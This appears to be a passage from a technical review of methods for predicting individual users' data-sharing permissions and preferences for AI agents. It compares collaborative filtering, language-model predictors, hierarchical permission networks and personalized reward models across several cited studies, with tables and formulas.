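*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* comes closest to directly testing such a checker. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about permissions, from a pool of 65 that covered eight areas of life, such as finance, travel and health. Each question described a task, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, and listed the data a named tool would receive. For each piece of data, the person could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked next time, refuse this time but be asked next time, or never share it. In a quarter of the questions, the list included data that the task didn't need.

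To train and test their models, the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, and only from people who had given such answers for at least five tasks. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people, with 5,244 approvals and 2,319 refusals. It excluded every answer that told the assistant to ask again. Those were more than half of the answers in cases where the task needed the data, since people chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%. The models therefore learned to tell approvals from refusals, but not to recognize when a checker should give its third verdict and ask the person.

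Wu and colleagues compared three models. The first was LightGCN, trained on everybody's decisions. The second was a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which predicted a person's next decision from their earlier ones and a description of them (age range, education, gender, use of AI, trust in AI, concern for privacy). The third was a hybrid, in which the same language model was also given some of LightGCN's predictions for that person as further examples. The researchers used only LightGCN's most confident predictions, about 35% of the total, because including all of them made the hybrid less accurate.

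| Model | Accuracy on all decisions | Refusals wrongly allowed | Accuracy when most confident | Coverage when most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The hybrid was the most accurate overall, but it beat the language model alone by only 0.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the reported margins of error. Other people's decisions made a clearer difference to how reliable the most confident predictions were. For the language model alone, those predictions were right 89.9% of the time. LightGCN, which didn't use the wording of requests, had more accurate confident predictions, and they covered more of the decisions. It also did slightly better than the hybrid on this measure. Agreement among many similar people is plausibly a better sign of a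 safe prediction than a language model's stated confidence.

All of these figures are for people with a fair amount of choice history. The researchers split each person's answers, about 42 decisions, into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, so the models had roughly 33 of that person's decisions to learn from.

### With little or no history

Wu and colleagues also ran the hybrid with less of each person's history. The table below converts the paper's error rates into approximate numbers of mistakes and adds a comparison the paper lacks, a rule that allows everything.

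| Tasks in the person's history | Accuracy | Wrongly allowed (of 2,319) | Wrongly refused (of 5,244) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9% | 710 | 1,799 |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 589 | 1,096 |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 492 | 860 |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 434 | 802 |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 352 | 776 |
| (allowing everything) | 69.3% | 2,319 | 0 |

With no history, the model was less accurate than allowing everything, but it overrode only about 710 of the 2,319 refusals, while allowing everything would override them all. The tradeoff was that it refused about a third of what people wanted to share. A rule that followed the majority separately for each request would score at least 69.3% on these decisions, and probably much more, because people agree about some kinds of data and not about others. The paper doesn't report that rule's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the 85.1% comes from knowing the person and how much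 from knowing which requests people generally accept.

The model with no history saw only a description of the person, so its 66.9% accuracy is a poor guide to how well a population prior built from other people's decisions could do. Adding one to four tasks of history raised accuracy by 10.8 points, while the next dozen or so added only 7.4. Most of the early improvement came from fewer wrong refusals. Wrong approvals, which are usually the more dangerous mistake for a checker, fell more slowly.

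"One to four tasks" is a longer record than it sounds, though, because each task asked about several pieces of data. A quarter of the usual history is about eight separate decisions per person, while Ines has only two.

### Who gets the wrong predictions

The hybrid predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of the 181 people. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of people and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Some of this gap is luck. If the model had been 85% accurate for everyone, with 42 independent decisions per person, the top and bottom fifths would still have averaged about 93% and 77%. The actual gap is nearly twice as large, so the model is probably much less accurate for some people than for others.

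The two groups did not differ significantly in trust in AI, concern for privacy or frequency of AI use. They did differ significantly in length of history, which averaged 11.7 tasks for the well-predicted group and 9.4 for the badly predicted one. People in the badly predicted group also tended to be less consistent from one area of life to another. One participant had a simple, ordinary pattern of usually sharing data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refusing for finance, shopping and social ones. The model predicted 49% of that person's decisions correctly, which is about chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the pattern from whichever areas it had seen more of to the rest.

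Borrowed predictions were also less accurate for the people who most needed help. LightGCN's confident recommendations were right 99.5% of the time for the well-predicted group and 89.5% for the badly predicted one. The language model nearly always followed the correct recommendations, but it tended to follow the incorrect ones too, even though it also had the person's own decisions.

Accuracy also depended on the type of data to be shared. The model was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, on which nearly everyone agrees. It was right 59% of the time about payment details and 64% about employment details, on which people disagree more. In these cases it mostly erred toward refusal. Where people had said that the assistant could always share their payment details, the model predicted a refusal 87.5% of the time. Such errors are cautious, but they make the agent less useful to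 people who want it to pay for things. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving such data out of the automatic predictions, in which case the checker would have to ask the user.

### How wide to make a column

An agent constantly receives new kinds of requests, and Wu and colleagues note that collaborative filtering alone cannot predict anything about data types missing from its table. A designer can reduce the number of empty columns by making each one broader, such as a single column for travel, but the checker would then treat all travel requests alike. In the survey, people chose "always share" for 44% of the travel requests that involved their calendar, but for only 18% of those that involved their cloud drive, where the assistant would fetch passport scans and visa records.

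The language model in the hybrid avoids this problem by using the text of the request. If nobody has ever decided about sending heart-rate data to an insurer, the model can still recognize that the request resembles others for medical data. For a new person with no record, it can use what that person is willing to write about their preferences. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, using smartphone permissions such as a taxi app's access to the microphone. They collected 307 short privacy statements and 14,682 decisions, and had language models make the same decisions with and without the statements. The statements ranged from vague ones, such as "I am very concerned about my privacy", to specific rules, such as sharing location only for navigation.

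Without the statements, the models matched the majority's decision on up to 86% of the tasks, but agreed with some individuals as little as 27% of the time. A language model used this way has its own population prior, learned in training, which, like any population prior, can be badly wrong about an individual. The statements improved agreement overall, most of all for very privacy-conscious people, whose preferences were furthest from the majority's. Agreement fell for some participants, which the researchers link to statements that were poorly written or didn't match the person's later decisions.

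Groschupp and colleagues then showed people the model's reasoning in cases where it had contradicted their decisions. In 49% of these cases, people preferred the model's decision to their own. Participants may have been too ready to accept a fluent explanation, but that probably doesn't account for the whole result. Wu and colleagues found that when people wrongly believed a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Both results complicate the idea of accuracy, because the table records what people decided, including their mistakes, and a checker that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat the mistakes.

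### Predicting linked permissions from a profile

So far we have treated each cell of the table as independent, but some permissions depend on others. An agent can't place an order unless it may also fill the shopping cart and use the card. A method that predicts each permission separately can approve the order but refuse the card, leaving the checker to decide which prediction to discard. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) proposes a neural network called PATH that rules out such contradictions. Its inputs are a person's profile, such as age group and trust in AI, and a fixed diagram of which permissions depend on which. It outputs a probability for each permission in the diagram.

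For person $i$ and permission $j$, the network first estimates $q_{ij}$, the probability that the person grants the permission if they have already granted everything it depends on. It then multiplies this by the probabilities of the permissions directly above it, its "parents":

$$\hat p_{ij} = q_{ij} \prod_{k \in \text{parents}(j)} \hat p_{ik}$$

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that someone lets the agent fill the cart, a 0.6 probability that they let it use the card, and a 0.8 probability that they let it place the order if it can do both. PATH multiplies these to give the order a probability of 0.43. A permission never gets a higher probability than any of its parents, so at any single threshold PATH never predicts that a permission is granted while one of its parents is denied.

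However, multiplying the parents' probabilities treats the parents as independent, and permissions rarely are. If the same half of the population grants two parent permissions, and all of those people also grant the permission that depends on both, that permission's true probability is 0.5, but PATH's estimate can't exceed 0.25, the product of the parents' probabilities. This problem doesn't arise when each permission has only one parent, because the formula is then the chain rule of probability.

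Unlike collaborative filtering, PATH does not use the person's own decisions. It learns from other people how profiles relate to permission decisions, and gives two people with the same profile the same predictions, whatever either has decided before. It could fill Noah's row once Noah had answered a few questions about age and attitudes, but Ines's refusal to share her phone number would not affect her predictions. New requests remain a problem, because the network has to learn a separate vector for each permission from recorded decisions.

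Cui and colleagues tested PATH on the survey data from Wu and colleagues, arranged as a tree of 447 permissions with 78% of the cells empty. They counted only "always share" as a yes and the other three answers as a no. This differs from the hybrid model's task and is in one respect closer to what a checker needs, because wanting the agent to ask first now counts as a no to automatic approval.

They compared PATH with four other methods, two built on logistic regression and two on neural networks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no, so 0.5 is chance. F1 combines the share of predicted yeses that are right with the share of actual yeses that the model finds.

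| Method | AUC | F1 | Contradictory predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.550 | 0.360 | 11.3% |
| Chained logistic regressions | 0.521 | 0.233 | 0 |
| HMCN-F (neural network) | 0.676 | 0.303 | 0.1% |
| C-HMCNN (neural network) | 0.678 | 0.286 | 0 |
| PATH | 0.677 | 0.406 | 0 |

PATH has the best F1, but it ranks permissions no better than the other two neural networks. Their AUCs are nearly equal, so much of PATH's lead in F1 probably reflects where the fixed threshold of 0.5 happened to fall for each network, and a different threshold might close a good part of the gap. PATH's F1 of 0.406 is also low. A rule that approved everything would score higher if more than about a quarter of the test answers were "always share", and in the original survey the figure was 34% for data that the task needed. The data are also a weak test of the gating, because each piece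 of data in the tree belongs to only one task and each task to only one area of life. The tree therefore has no case like the order that needs both the cart and the card.

The network did much better on artificial data. Its AUC was 0.90 in a simulation where the researchers used a formula to generate permissions from the profiles, and 0.77 on 500 imaginary users whose profiles and answers ChatGPT wrote. The second figure is hard to interpret because the researchers told ChatGPT that users with high privacy concern should refuse more and users with high trust should grant more, so a model that finds those patterns has recovered the instructions. Real participants also differed, but modestly. For instance, people under 25 chose "always share" for 35% of requests, and people over 55 for about 26%.

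According to the main text, in the test on real people, Cui and colleagues trained every method on 150 participants plus 500 synthetic participants that ChatGPT had generated from those 150, and tested on the remaining 51. The prompt in the appendix reverses these numbers, with 51 participants for training and 150 for testing. If the prompt is right, nearly all of the training data was synthetic, and all of it came from the answers of 51 people.

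Under either reading, the synthetic participants can't add information about how people differ, because everything ChatGPT had about this population was already in the training set. They might smooth out chance patterns in a small sample, or they might exaggerate any stereotypes ChatGPT associates with a profile. The prompt requires a note that the records are not 500 independent human respondents. The paper gives no results for training on the real participants alone, which would have shown whether the synthetic ones helped.

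The proof that PATH's estimates approach the true probabilities as data accumulate also requires that, among people with the same profile, whether a decision is on record doesn't depend on what the decision was. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

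## Personalized reward models for language-model assistants

Collaborative filtering and PATH cannot judge a request that nobody has faced before, but a model that takes the request's wording as input can attempt to. Most research on models that use the wording and also adapt to individuals concerns chat assistants, whose developers rely on *reward models*. A reward model is a neural network, usually built from a language model, that takes a request and a possible answer and returns a score. Developers train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers, then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. A *personalized reward model* scores answers for one particular person.

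### From one score for everyone to a score for each person

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $f(r)$ is the score of answer $r$, the probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{f(a)}}{e^{f(a)} + e^{f(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(a) - f(b))}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with the difference between two scores in place of $V/s$. Neither score depends on who is choosing. Suppose an agent drafts two replies to a client, one two lines long and the other two paragraphs long, and 70% of people would rather send the short one. Training then raises the short reply's score above the long one's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the model gives everyone a 70% chance of preferring the short reply. That is the right figure for someone whose preferences are unknown, but the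 model gives the same figure for someone who has chosen the long reply twenty times in a row.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, write the personalized version by giving the score a second input, the person $u$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(u,a) - f(u,b))}}$$

The short reply can now score 3 points higher for one person, who then prefers it with probability 95%, and 3 points lower for another, who prefers it with probability 5%. In practice $u$ is a vector, as in matrix factorization, and the network can learn its training users' vectors along with its weights. A new user has no vector, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce one from a few comparisons.

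### Estimating a newcomer's vector

An early method from 2024, variational preference learning, trains a second network called an encoder. The encoder takes a handful of the person's comparisons, $D$, and returns a probability distribution $q(z \mid D)$ over their vector $z$, without any refitting. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(D \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

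The first term is high when the vectors that the encoder favors would reproduce the person's comparisons. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the population prior $p(z)$. Each extra comparison adds to the first term, so the estimate is again shrunk toward the prior, and less so as comparisons accumulate. Here, though, a network has learned from other people's data how far a given set of comparisons should move the estimate.

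Another approach leaves less to estimate. It assumes that everyone's score is a weighted sum of the same few reward functions:

$$f(u, r) = \sum_{b} w_{ub}\, f_b(r)$$

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, learns the shared functions $f_b$ from everybody's comparisons and then fits only the weights for a newcomer. Suppose there are two shared functions, one that rewards brevity and one that rewards completeness. The short reply scores 2 points more than the long one on brevity and 1 point less on completeness. For someone who puts weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on completeness, the difference is $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$, so choosing the short reply suggests that $w$ is above a third. If the weights must sum to one, even ten shared functions leave only nine weights to find. However, some people may not fit any mixture. If none of the functions responds to whether a reply commits the sender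 to a date, no set of weights can describe someone who cares about that.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in reverse, to simulate people. The researchers took ten existing reward models as the shared functions and drew random weights to create 1,000 users, who then chose among eight good answers to each prompt. A majority of these users chose the same answer for only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead prompted a single reward model to judge as each of 1,000 written personas would, a majority chose the same answer for nearly 90% of the prompts. This suggests that describing a person in the prompt may barely change which answer a model prefers, though it doesn't establish which population is closer to real people.

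### Averaging over well-matched users

CoPL gets a new user's vector from earlier users. Choi and colleagues build a graph that links users to answers, with one kind of link for answers a user preferred and another for answers they rejected. LightGCN would leave out the links to rejected answers. The graph covers only answers that somebody has already compared, so the researchers combine its user vectors with a language model, which can score any text. The language model has eight small sets of extra weights, and the user's vector selects one of them.

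For a newcomer who has made a few comparisons, CoPL looks for earlier users who preferred at least one of the same answers and averages their vectors:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_u w_u\, e_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{e^{\gamma_u/\kappa}}{\sum_{v} e^{\gamma_v/\kappa}}, \qquad \gamma_u = \sum_{(a \succ b)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b})}}$$

Here $s_{u,a}$ is the graph's score for answer $a$ and user $u$, and the last sum runs over the newcomer's comparisons. So $\gamma_u$ is the log of the probability that user $u$ would have made all of the newcomer's choices. If $\kappa$ were 1, the weights would be those Bayes' rule gives when the newcomer is equally likely beforehand to resemble any of these users.

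But Choi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.07, which raises each probability to the power of about 14. Suppose one earlier user would have made the newcomer's choices with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule would give them weights of 56% and 44%, which fairly reflects how little the record distinguishes them. With $\kappa$ at 0.07, the weights are 96% and 4%, as if the newcomer had repeated the same choices about fourteen times. This does little harm if people choose with perfect consistency, but real people don't, so a slight resemblance gets counted as a near-certain match.

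### What happens on contested pairs

The main test of CoPL uses simulated users. Choi and colleagues started from a public dataset of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They created 10,000 users, half of whom always preferred the more helpful answer in a pair and half the more honest one. Each user compared eight pairs from a pool of 25,993. The researchers then used pairs outside the pool to measure how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the user preferred. They also separated the pairs on which the two groups agreed from those on which they disagreed.

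| Model | Groups agree | Contested | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 74.5% | 49.9% | 61.8% |
| I2E (a learned vector for each user) | 73.9% | 49.6% | 61.5% |
| I2E with ten shared vectors | 74.2% | 49.9% | 61.6% |
| Variational preference learning | 72.7% | 50.3% | 61.1% |
| PAL (distance from a personal ideal point) | 70.8% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| CoPL | 71.2% | 56.9% | 63.8% |
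| Separate model for each group | 71.9% | 57.7% | 64.5% |

The uniform model scores 50% on contested pairs because the groups are equally large and disagree about every such pair, so any fixed ranking is right for only half of the users. Surprisingly, the four models listed below it also did no better than chance on these pairs, even though they had a term for the person and eight comparisons from each user. Their overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because it is almost the same as the uniform model's. A developer who used one of them to personalize a checker would in effect be using a consensus model.

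CoPL gained 7 points on contested pairs and lost about 3 on the others. Roughly half of the test pairs were contested, so per thousand pairs it corrected about 36 predictions and introduced about 16 errors. It came close to the bottom row, whose models were each trained on only one group's comparisons. Still, 57% is poor when guessing gives 50%. The difficulty seems to lie in interpreting the text of the answers rather than in working out a person's tastes. When both answers were already in the graph, the graph alone predicted the simulated users' preferences about 85% of the time. Predicting the same users' preferences between unfamiliar answers was much harder, and Choi and colleagues suspect that their small, two-billion-parameter language model missed subtle differences between answers. A checker faces this harder task whenever an agent proposes something new.

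For 100 new users with eight comparisons each, CoPL's overall accuracy was 63.9%, as good as for the users it was trained on. With four groups of users instead of two, and 16 comparisons per user, it scored 61.6% for new users, compared with 55.7% for the uniform model. Almost all of this advantage came from linking users to one another. When the researchers replaced the graph's vectors with vectors learned separately for each user, accuracy for the training users in the four-group test fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, barely above the uniform model.

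Another simulation casts some doubt on the comparison. Half of its users preferred short summaries and half preferred long ones. CoPL was right about new users 97% of the time, and the other personalized models about 50%. But a model trained only on users from one group was right just 73% of the time, although it only had to learn to favor the length that group preferred. Choi and colleagues credit CoPL's lead to learning from both groups at once. It seems at least as likely that something in the training held the other models back, in which case training problems may also partly explain their failure on contested pairs.

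Simulated users also make cold start easier than it is, because they never choose against their own tastes and every newcomer belongs to a group that the model has seen thousands of times. Even so, the paper reports two conditions under which CoPL gets worse. When the ratio between the groups ranged from 1:9 to 9:1 in the test of helpfulness and honesty, accuracy rose for the majority and fell for the minority. CoPL also adapts badly when a newcomer has mostly compared answers that everyone ranks the same way. If the two groups disagree on half of all pairs, a person with only two comparisons has about a one-in-four chance of having seen no such pair, and their record then fits both groups equally well.

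### Personas written from past choices

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector, which is hard to inspect, with text. Its reward model is a language model that takes three of the person's earlier comparisons, writes a short persona, derives a list of weighted criteria for the current request, and scores each answer against them. The criteria and their weights can change with the request, whereas the logistic model of ticket buying kept a person's weights fixed. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model put 30 points on specific, usable suggestions and 20 on accuracy. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, it raised accuracy and nuance to 25 points and added 15 for exploring several philosophical views.

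Zhang and colleagues trained the model first on examples of such evaluations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for picking the answer that the user had preferred and for covering the preferences that the user had stated. To borrow from other people, they grouped the inferred preferences into 50 clusters, each represented by a *user prototype*. A newcomer goes to the nearest prototype, and the model finds the $n$ most similar users there. It then scores each answer $m$ times with criteria written for the newcomer and once with the preferences of each similar user:

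$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} s_x^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} s_w^{\text{similar}}$$

This method gives equal weight to a person's own scores and those borrowed from other people, however much is known about the person. A hierarchical model would give the borrowed scores less weight as the person's record grew. Fixed weights suit a test in which everyone supplies three comparisons, but they would be wrong for a checker with some users in their first week and others in their fifth year.

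The test used real people's comparisons, from 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models, and 720 participants in PRISM, a study focused on values and controversial topics. The table gives accuracy for models built on the same eight-billion-parameter language model. Standard errors are mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 points for Chatbot Arena and below 1.2 for PRISM.

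| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM, one own score | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 own scores | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 own and 8 borrowed | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 own scores | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 borrowed | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own and 16 borrowed | 72.6% | 64.6% |
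| 8 borrowed scores only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With real people, the single reward function beat variational preference learning and PAL by 5 to 10 points, whereas in CoPL's simulation those two methods had only failed to improve on it. P-GenRM improved on the single reward function, but mainly through the person's own comparisons. At the same total of 16 scores, replacing eight of the person's own scores with scores from similar users added about a point, and doubling the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lost more than three points. Scores from similar users alone were no better than the single reward function on Chatbot Arena and nearly 6 points worse on PRISM. People with similar inferred preferences evidently still disagree about many answers.

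The results for shorter records matter most for cold start. On Chatbot Arena, without borrowed scores, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 59.8% with one comparison per person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The model that ignores who is asking scored 67.2%, so the personalized model did worse with one comparison and was probably no better with two. The researchers argue that three comparisons are the minimum for judging whether a person is consistent. That may be right, but it is odd for accuracy to rise 8 points with the third comparison and not improve with the fourth, and with errors of around 2 points, some of this pattern could be noise. Either way, a checker with only Ines's two bookings would be safer using the population's preference than a persona inferred from those bookings.

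P-GenRM's separate cold-start test is less informative than its name suggests. It used LaMP-QA, a set of online forum questions with the askers' explanations of what they wanted. Six language models answered the questions, and three language models scored the answers against criteria drawn from those explanations to produce a reference ranking of the six in each of three subject areas. P-GenRM then ranked the same six models using three past interactions per person. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a general model almost thirty times larger, and 0.524 for an untrained model of P-GenRM's size.

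These rankings add up scores over all users, so a reward model could do well by recognizing which language model writes the best answers on average, without predicting any individual's preference. The correlation is also coarse, because with six items it can change only in steps of about 0.057. P-GenRM's lead over the larger model totals one such step across all three areas, so swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking could erase it.

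### How far general quality goes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried to test personal fit separately from general quality. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each with about five criteria based on what the asker had said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that met the criteria and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human raters scored both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the rejected answers were somewhat weaker (4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0). On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

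Most of the reward models received no information about the asker. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash again, still chose the right answer for 72% to 76% of the questions, depending on the subject area. Given the asker's true criteria, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. Its accuracy without information about the asker can't be due to personalization. Ma and colleagues attribute it to an overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. In one example, the asker's criteria included advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people with a problem at work would find useful. Differences in style may also have helped identify some of the right answers. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of common function words was correct 61% to 65% of the time. But when the researchers had every answer reworded, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more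 than about 2 points, so those models probably didn't depend on such cues.

A checker's designers could easily mistake that 76% for knowledge of the user. Only information about the person can close the remaining gap of 20-odd points between that figure and the result with the true criteria. But when Ma and colleagues pasted a profile of ten relevant past questions into the prompt, general reward models became less accurate. They did better when a separate network first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria. Profiles helped reward models designed for personalization in 12 of 15 cases when these were built on a language model with eight billion parameters, but results were mixed on a smaller one. With or without profiles, none of these personalized models beat Gemini 3 Flash without a profile.

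These profiles contain past questions but not past choices, and each person appears in the test only once. The researchers therefore had to adapt methods designed to learn from comparisons, such as variational preference learning, which makes the test somewhat unfair to those methods. The test does resemble a common form of cold start, though, in which an agent has plenty of a person's messages and searches but no record of what they accepted or refused.

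Ma and colleagues also checked whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers. They had a small language model write 16 answers to each question, used a reward model to pick one, and scored the picks against the asker's criteria. Of the six reward models they tried, the least accurate on the benchmark produced the second-best picks. The mayonnaise study found a similar mismatch between accuracy and profit.

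### From better answers to permitted actions

Even an accurate reward model can't serve as a checker without some changes, because its scores have no zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to one person's scores for all possible answers to a request changes none of the predicted comparisons. Scores of 4.2 for "buy the $160 ticket" and 3.1 for "buy the $210 ticket" therefore imply a 75% probability that Ines prefers the cheaper ticket, but they don't show whether she wants the agent to buy either one.

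The natural remedy is to add outcomes such as doing nothing or asking first to the training comparisons. The score for buying minus the score for doing nothing would then be the $V/s$ of the acceptance model, and a high score for "ask me first" would correspond to the checker's second verdict. Datasets of chat answers don't contain such comparisons. People who rate two drafts of an email have already agreed to see a draft, and the worse draft does them no harm because nobody sends it.

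A reward model may also measure something that has little to do with permission. For instance, *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to judge how closely a text matches a person's writing style, from as little as one sample. A checker could use it to notice that a drafted message doesn't sound like Ines. But a message can sound exactly like her and still accept an invitation she meant to decline.

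### Predicting which steps people want

Data on actions themselves are rarer. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) collected such data from 19 computer science researchers over five weeks. Each participant chose questions for an agent that searches scientific papers and writes a report. Before the agent wrote a report, the participant saw eight proposed steps, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies, and ticked the ones they wanted. This gave 8,103 decisions, each about a single step.

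Language models then had to predict the decisions from examples in the prompt. Their score is the average of F1 for wanted steps and F1 for unwanted steps, so a model can't score well by predicting that people want every step. The results below are for GPT-5 and have standard errors of about 0.02.

| Information in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| (random guessing) | 0.497 |
| 1,000 decisions sampled from all users | 0.614 |
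| As many as the person's own, sampled from all users | 0.600 |
| All the person's own earlier decisions | 0.683 |
| The person's ten oldest decisions | 0.628 |
| The person's ten newest decisions | 0.635 |
| Five rules that the person wrote | 0.603 |
| Five rules inferred from the person's decisions | 0.631 |

With equal numbers of examples, the person's own decisions predicted better than a mixture of everyone's, by 0.08. The other four language models also did better with the person's history than with the mixture. Ten of the person's decisions, little more than one list of eight, worked about as well as 1,000 decisions from the whole group. Participants' statements of what they wanted were less predictive than their choices. Adding research papers they had picked to reflect their interests made the predictions worse, much as the raw profiles did in Personalized RewardBench.

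The mixture helped little for someone with no past decisions. By a slightly different average, GPT-5 scored 0.62 with no examples and 0.63 with the 1,000 from all users. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro gained a little more, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B got worse. This is only weak evidence against population priors in general, because putting a random sample of other people's decisions into a prompt is about the crudest way to build one. The model has to infer which examples matter and how much people differ. Balepur and colleagues didn't try a hierarchical model, a search for similar users, or a combination of the person's decisions with other people's.

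An F1 of 0.68 is also far too low to let an agent act alone. Participants wanted 68% of the proposed steps in the test data. GPT-5 was right on 72% of decisions with the person's history and 67% with the mixture, so a rule that approved every step would have been more accurate than GPT-5 with the mixture and within 5 points of GPT-5 with the history. That rule would also have overridden every refusal. The refusals were mild, such as turning down an unwanted table or a detour into another field, and all came from people in one profession. None of the decisions involved paying for something or sharing a document, and the figures may not carry over to decisions of that kind.

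Participants' earlier decisions were more useful for suggesting steps than for approving them. In a follow-up with 18 of the participants, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-4.1 propose steps from different information about each person. Participants accepted 86% of the steps based on their earlier decisions, 82% of those based only on the question, 74% of those based on their written rules and 68% of those based on research papers. Only about 12% of the steps based on earlier decisions overlapped with those based on the question alone, so using the earlier decisions mostly produced different suggestions that participants accepted about as often.

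Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Five months after the first study, the same 18 people chose steps again for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their original ones with an F1 of 0.672, while GPT-5, using their history, scored 0.664 on the same questions. Consistency varied widely between people, from an F1 of 0.945 for one participant to 0.434 for another. GPT-5 fell well short for some of the most consistent people, whose preferences a better model could presumably learn.

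For others, the purpose had changed. One participant originally wanted a report on fall detection to begin with short definitions, to suit its readers. Five months later, they rejected that step because they didn't need to be told what a fall is. Their earlier choice was good evidence of what they wanted in a report for other people, but not of who the next report was for.

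## Demographic profiles, stereotyping and fairness to the individual

Before a person has made any relevant choices, a checker may have data on their age, sex, language or home town, or be able to infer some of these from a name or a way of speaking. It can then replace the general population prior with one for people of that kind. This is *stereotyping*, attributing a preference to a person because of a group they belong to or appear to belong to. The word is normally a criticism, but it was a technical term in one of the earliest programs to adapt to individual users.

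### Stereotypes as revisable defaults

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that suggested novels to people it had no information about. Grundy asked new users for their name and a few words of self-description, each of which could activate one or more stereotypes. A stereotype was a list of traits, each with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The stereotype for sports fans, for instance, put their liking for thrills at 5, the top of the scale, with a rating of 700. Everyone also got a stereotype called ANY-PERSON, whose middling values had such low ratings that any specific information displaced them. When stereotypes disagreed about a trait, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by the ratings. ANY-PERSON was in effect a population prior, and the other stereotypes were priors for particular groups.

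In one session, a user named John Greene described himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy inferred from his first name that he was a man and so liked fast plots, and from "Jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religion. It suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When Greene turned the book down, Grundy went through its reasons for the suggestion, starting with the least certain, until he said that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy then corrected that entry in his profile, which it could do because it stored the source of each entry. It also adjusted the stereotypes as more people used it. The stereotype for men began with a strong taste for suspense, which weakened because most of the men who tried the program were intellectuals who liked calmer books.

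Rich watched 23 people use Grundy. They said they might like 72% of the books it chose using its model of them (102 of 141) and 47% of the books it chose at random (54 of 114). This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the stereotypes, because Grundy also used its model to pick which features of a book to mention, but described the random books by random features. Several stereotypes could also agree and still be wrong about a person. Ten users matched at least one stereotype that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science. Nine of them were interested, and the one who wasn't had matched three such stereotypes.

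When Grundy guessed wrong, its users lost only the time it took to reject a suggestion, but a checker that approves a purchase on the same kind of guess can let the agent spend a person's money on something they don't want.

### How much a group label says about one person

Suppose again that the value of a refund averages $40 across travellers, with a standard deviation of $30. Suppose also that half of them are over 50, and that the older half averages $50 and the younger half $30. The variance then splits into a part between the groups and a part within them:

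$$\tau^2 = \tau_{\text{between}}^2 + \tau_{\text{within}}^2, \qquad 900 = 100 + 800$$

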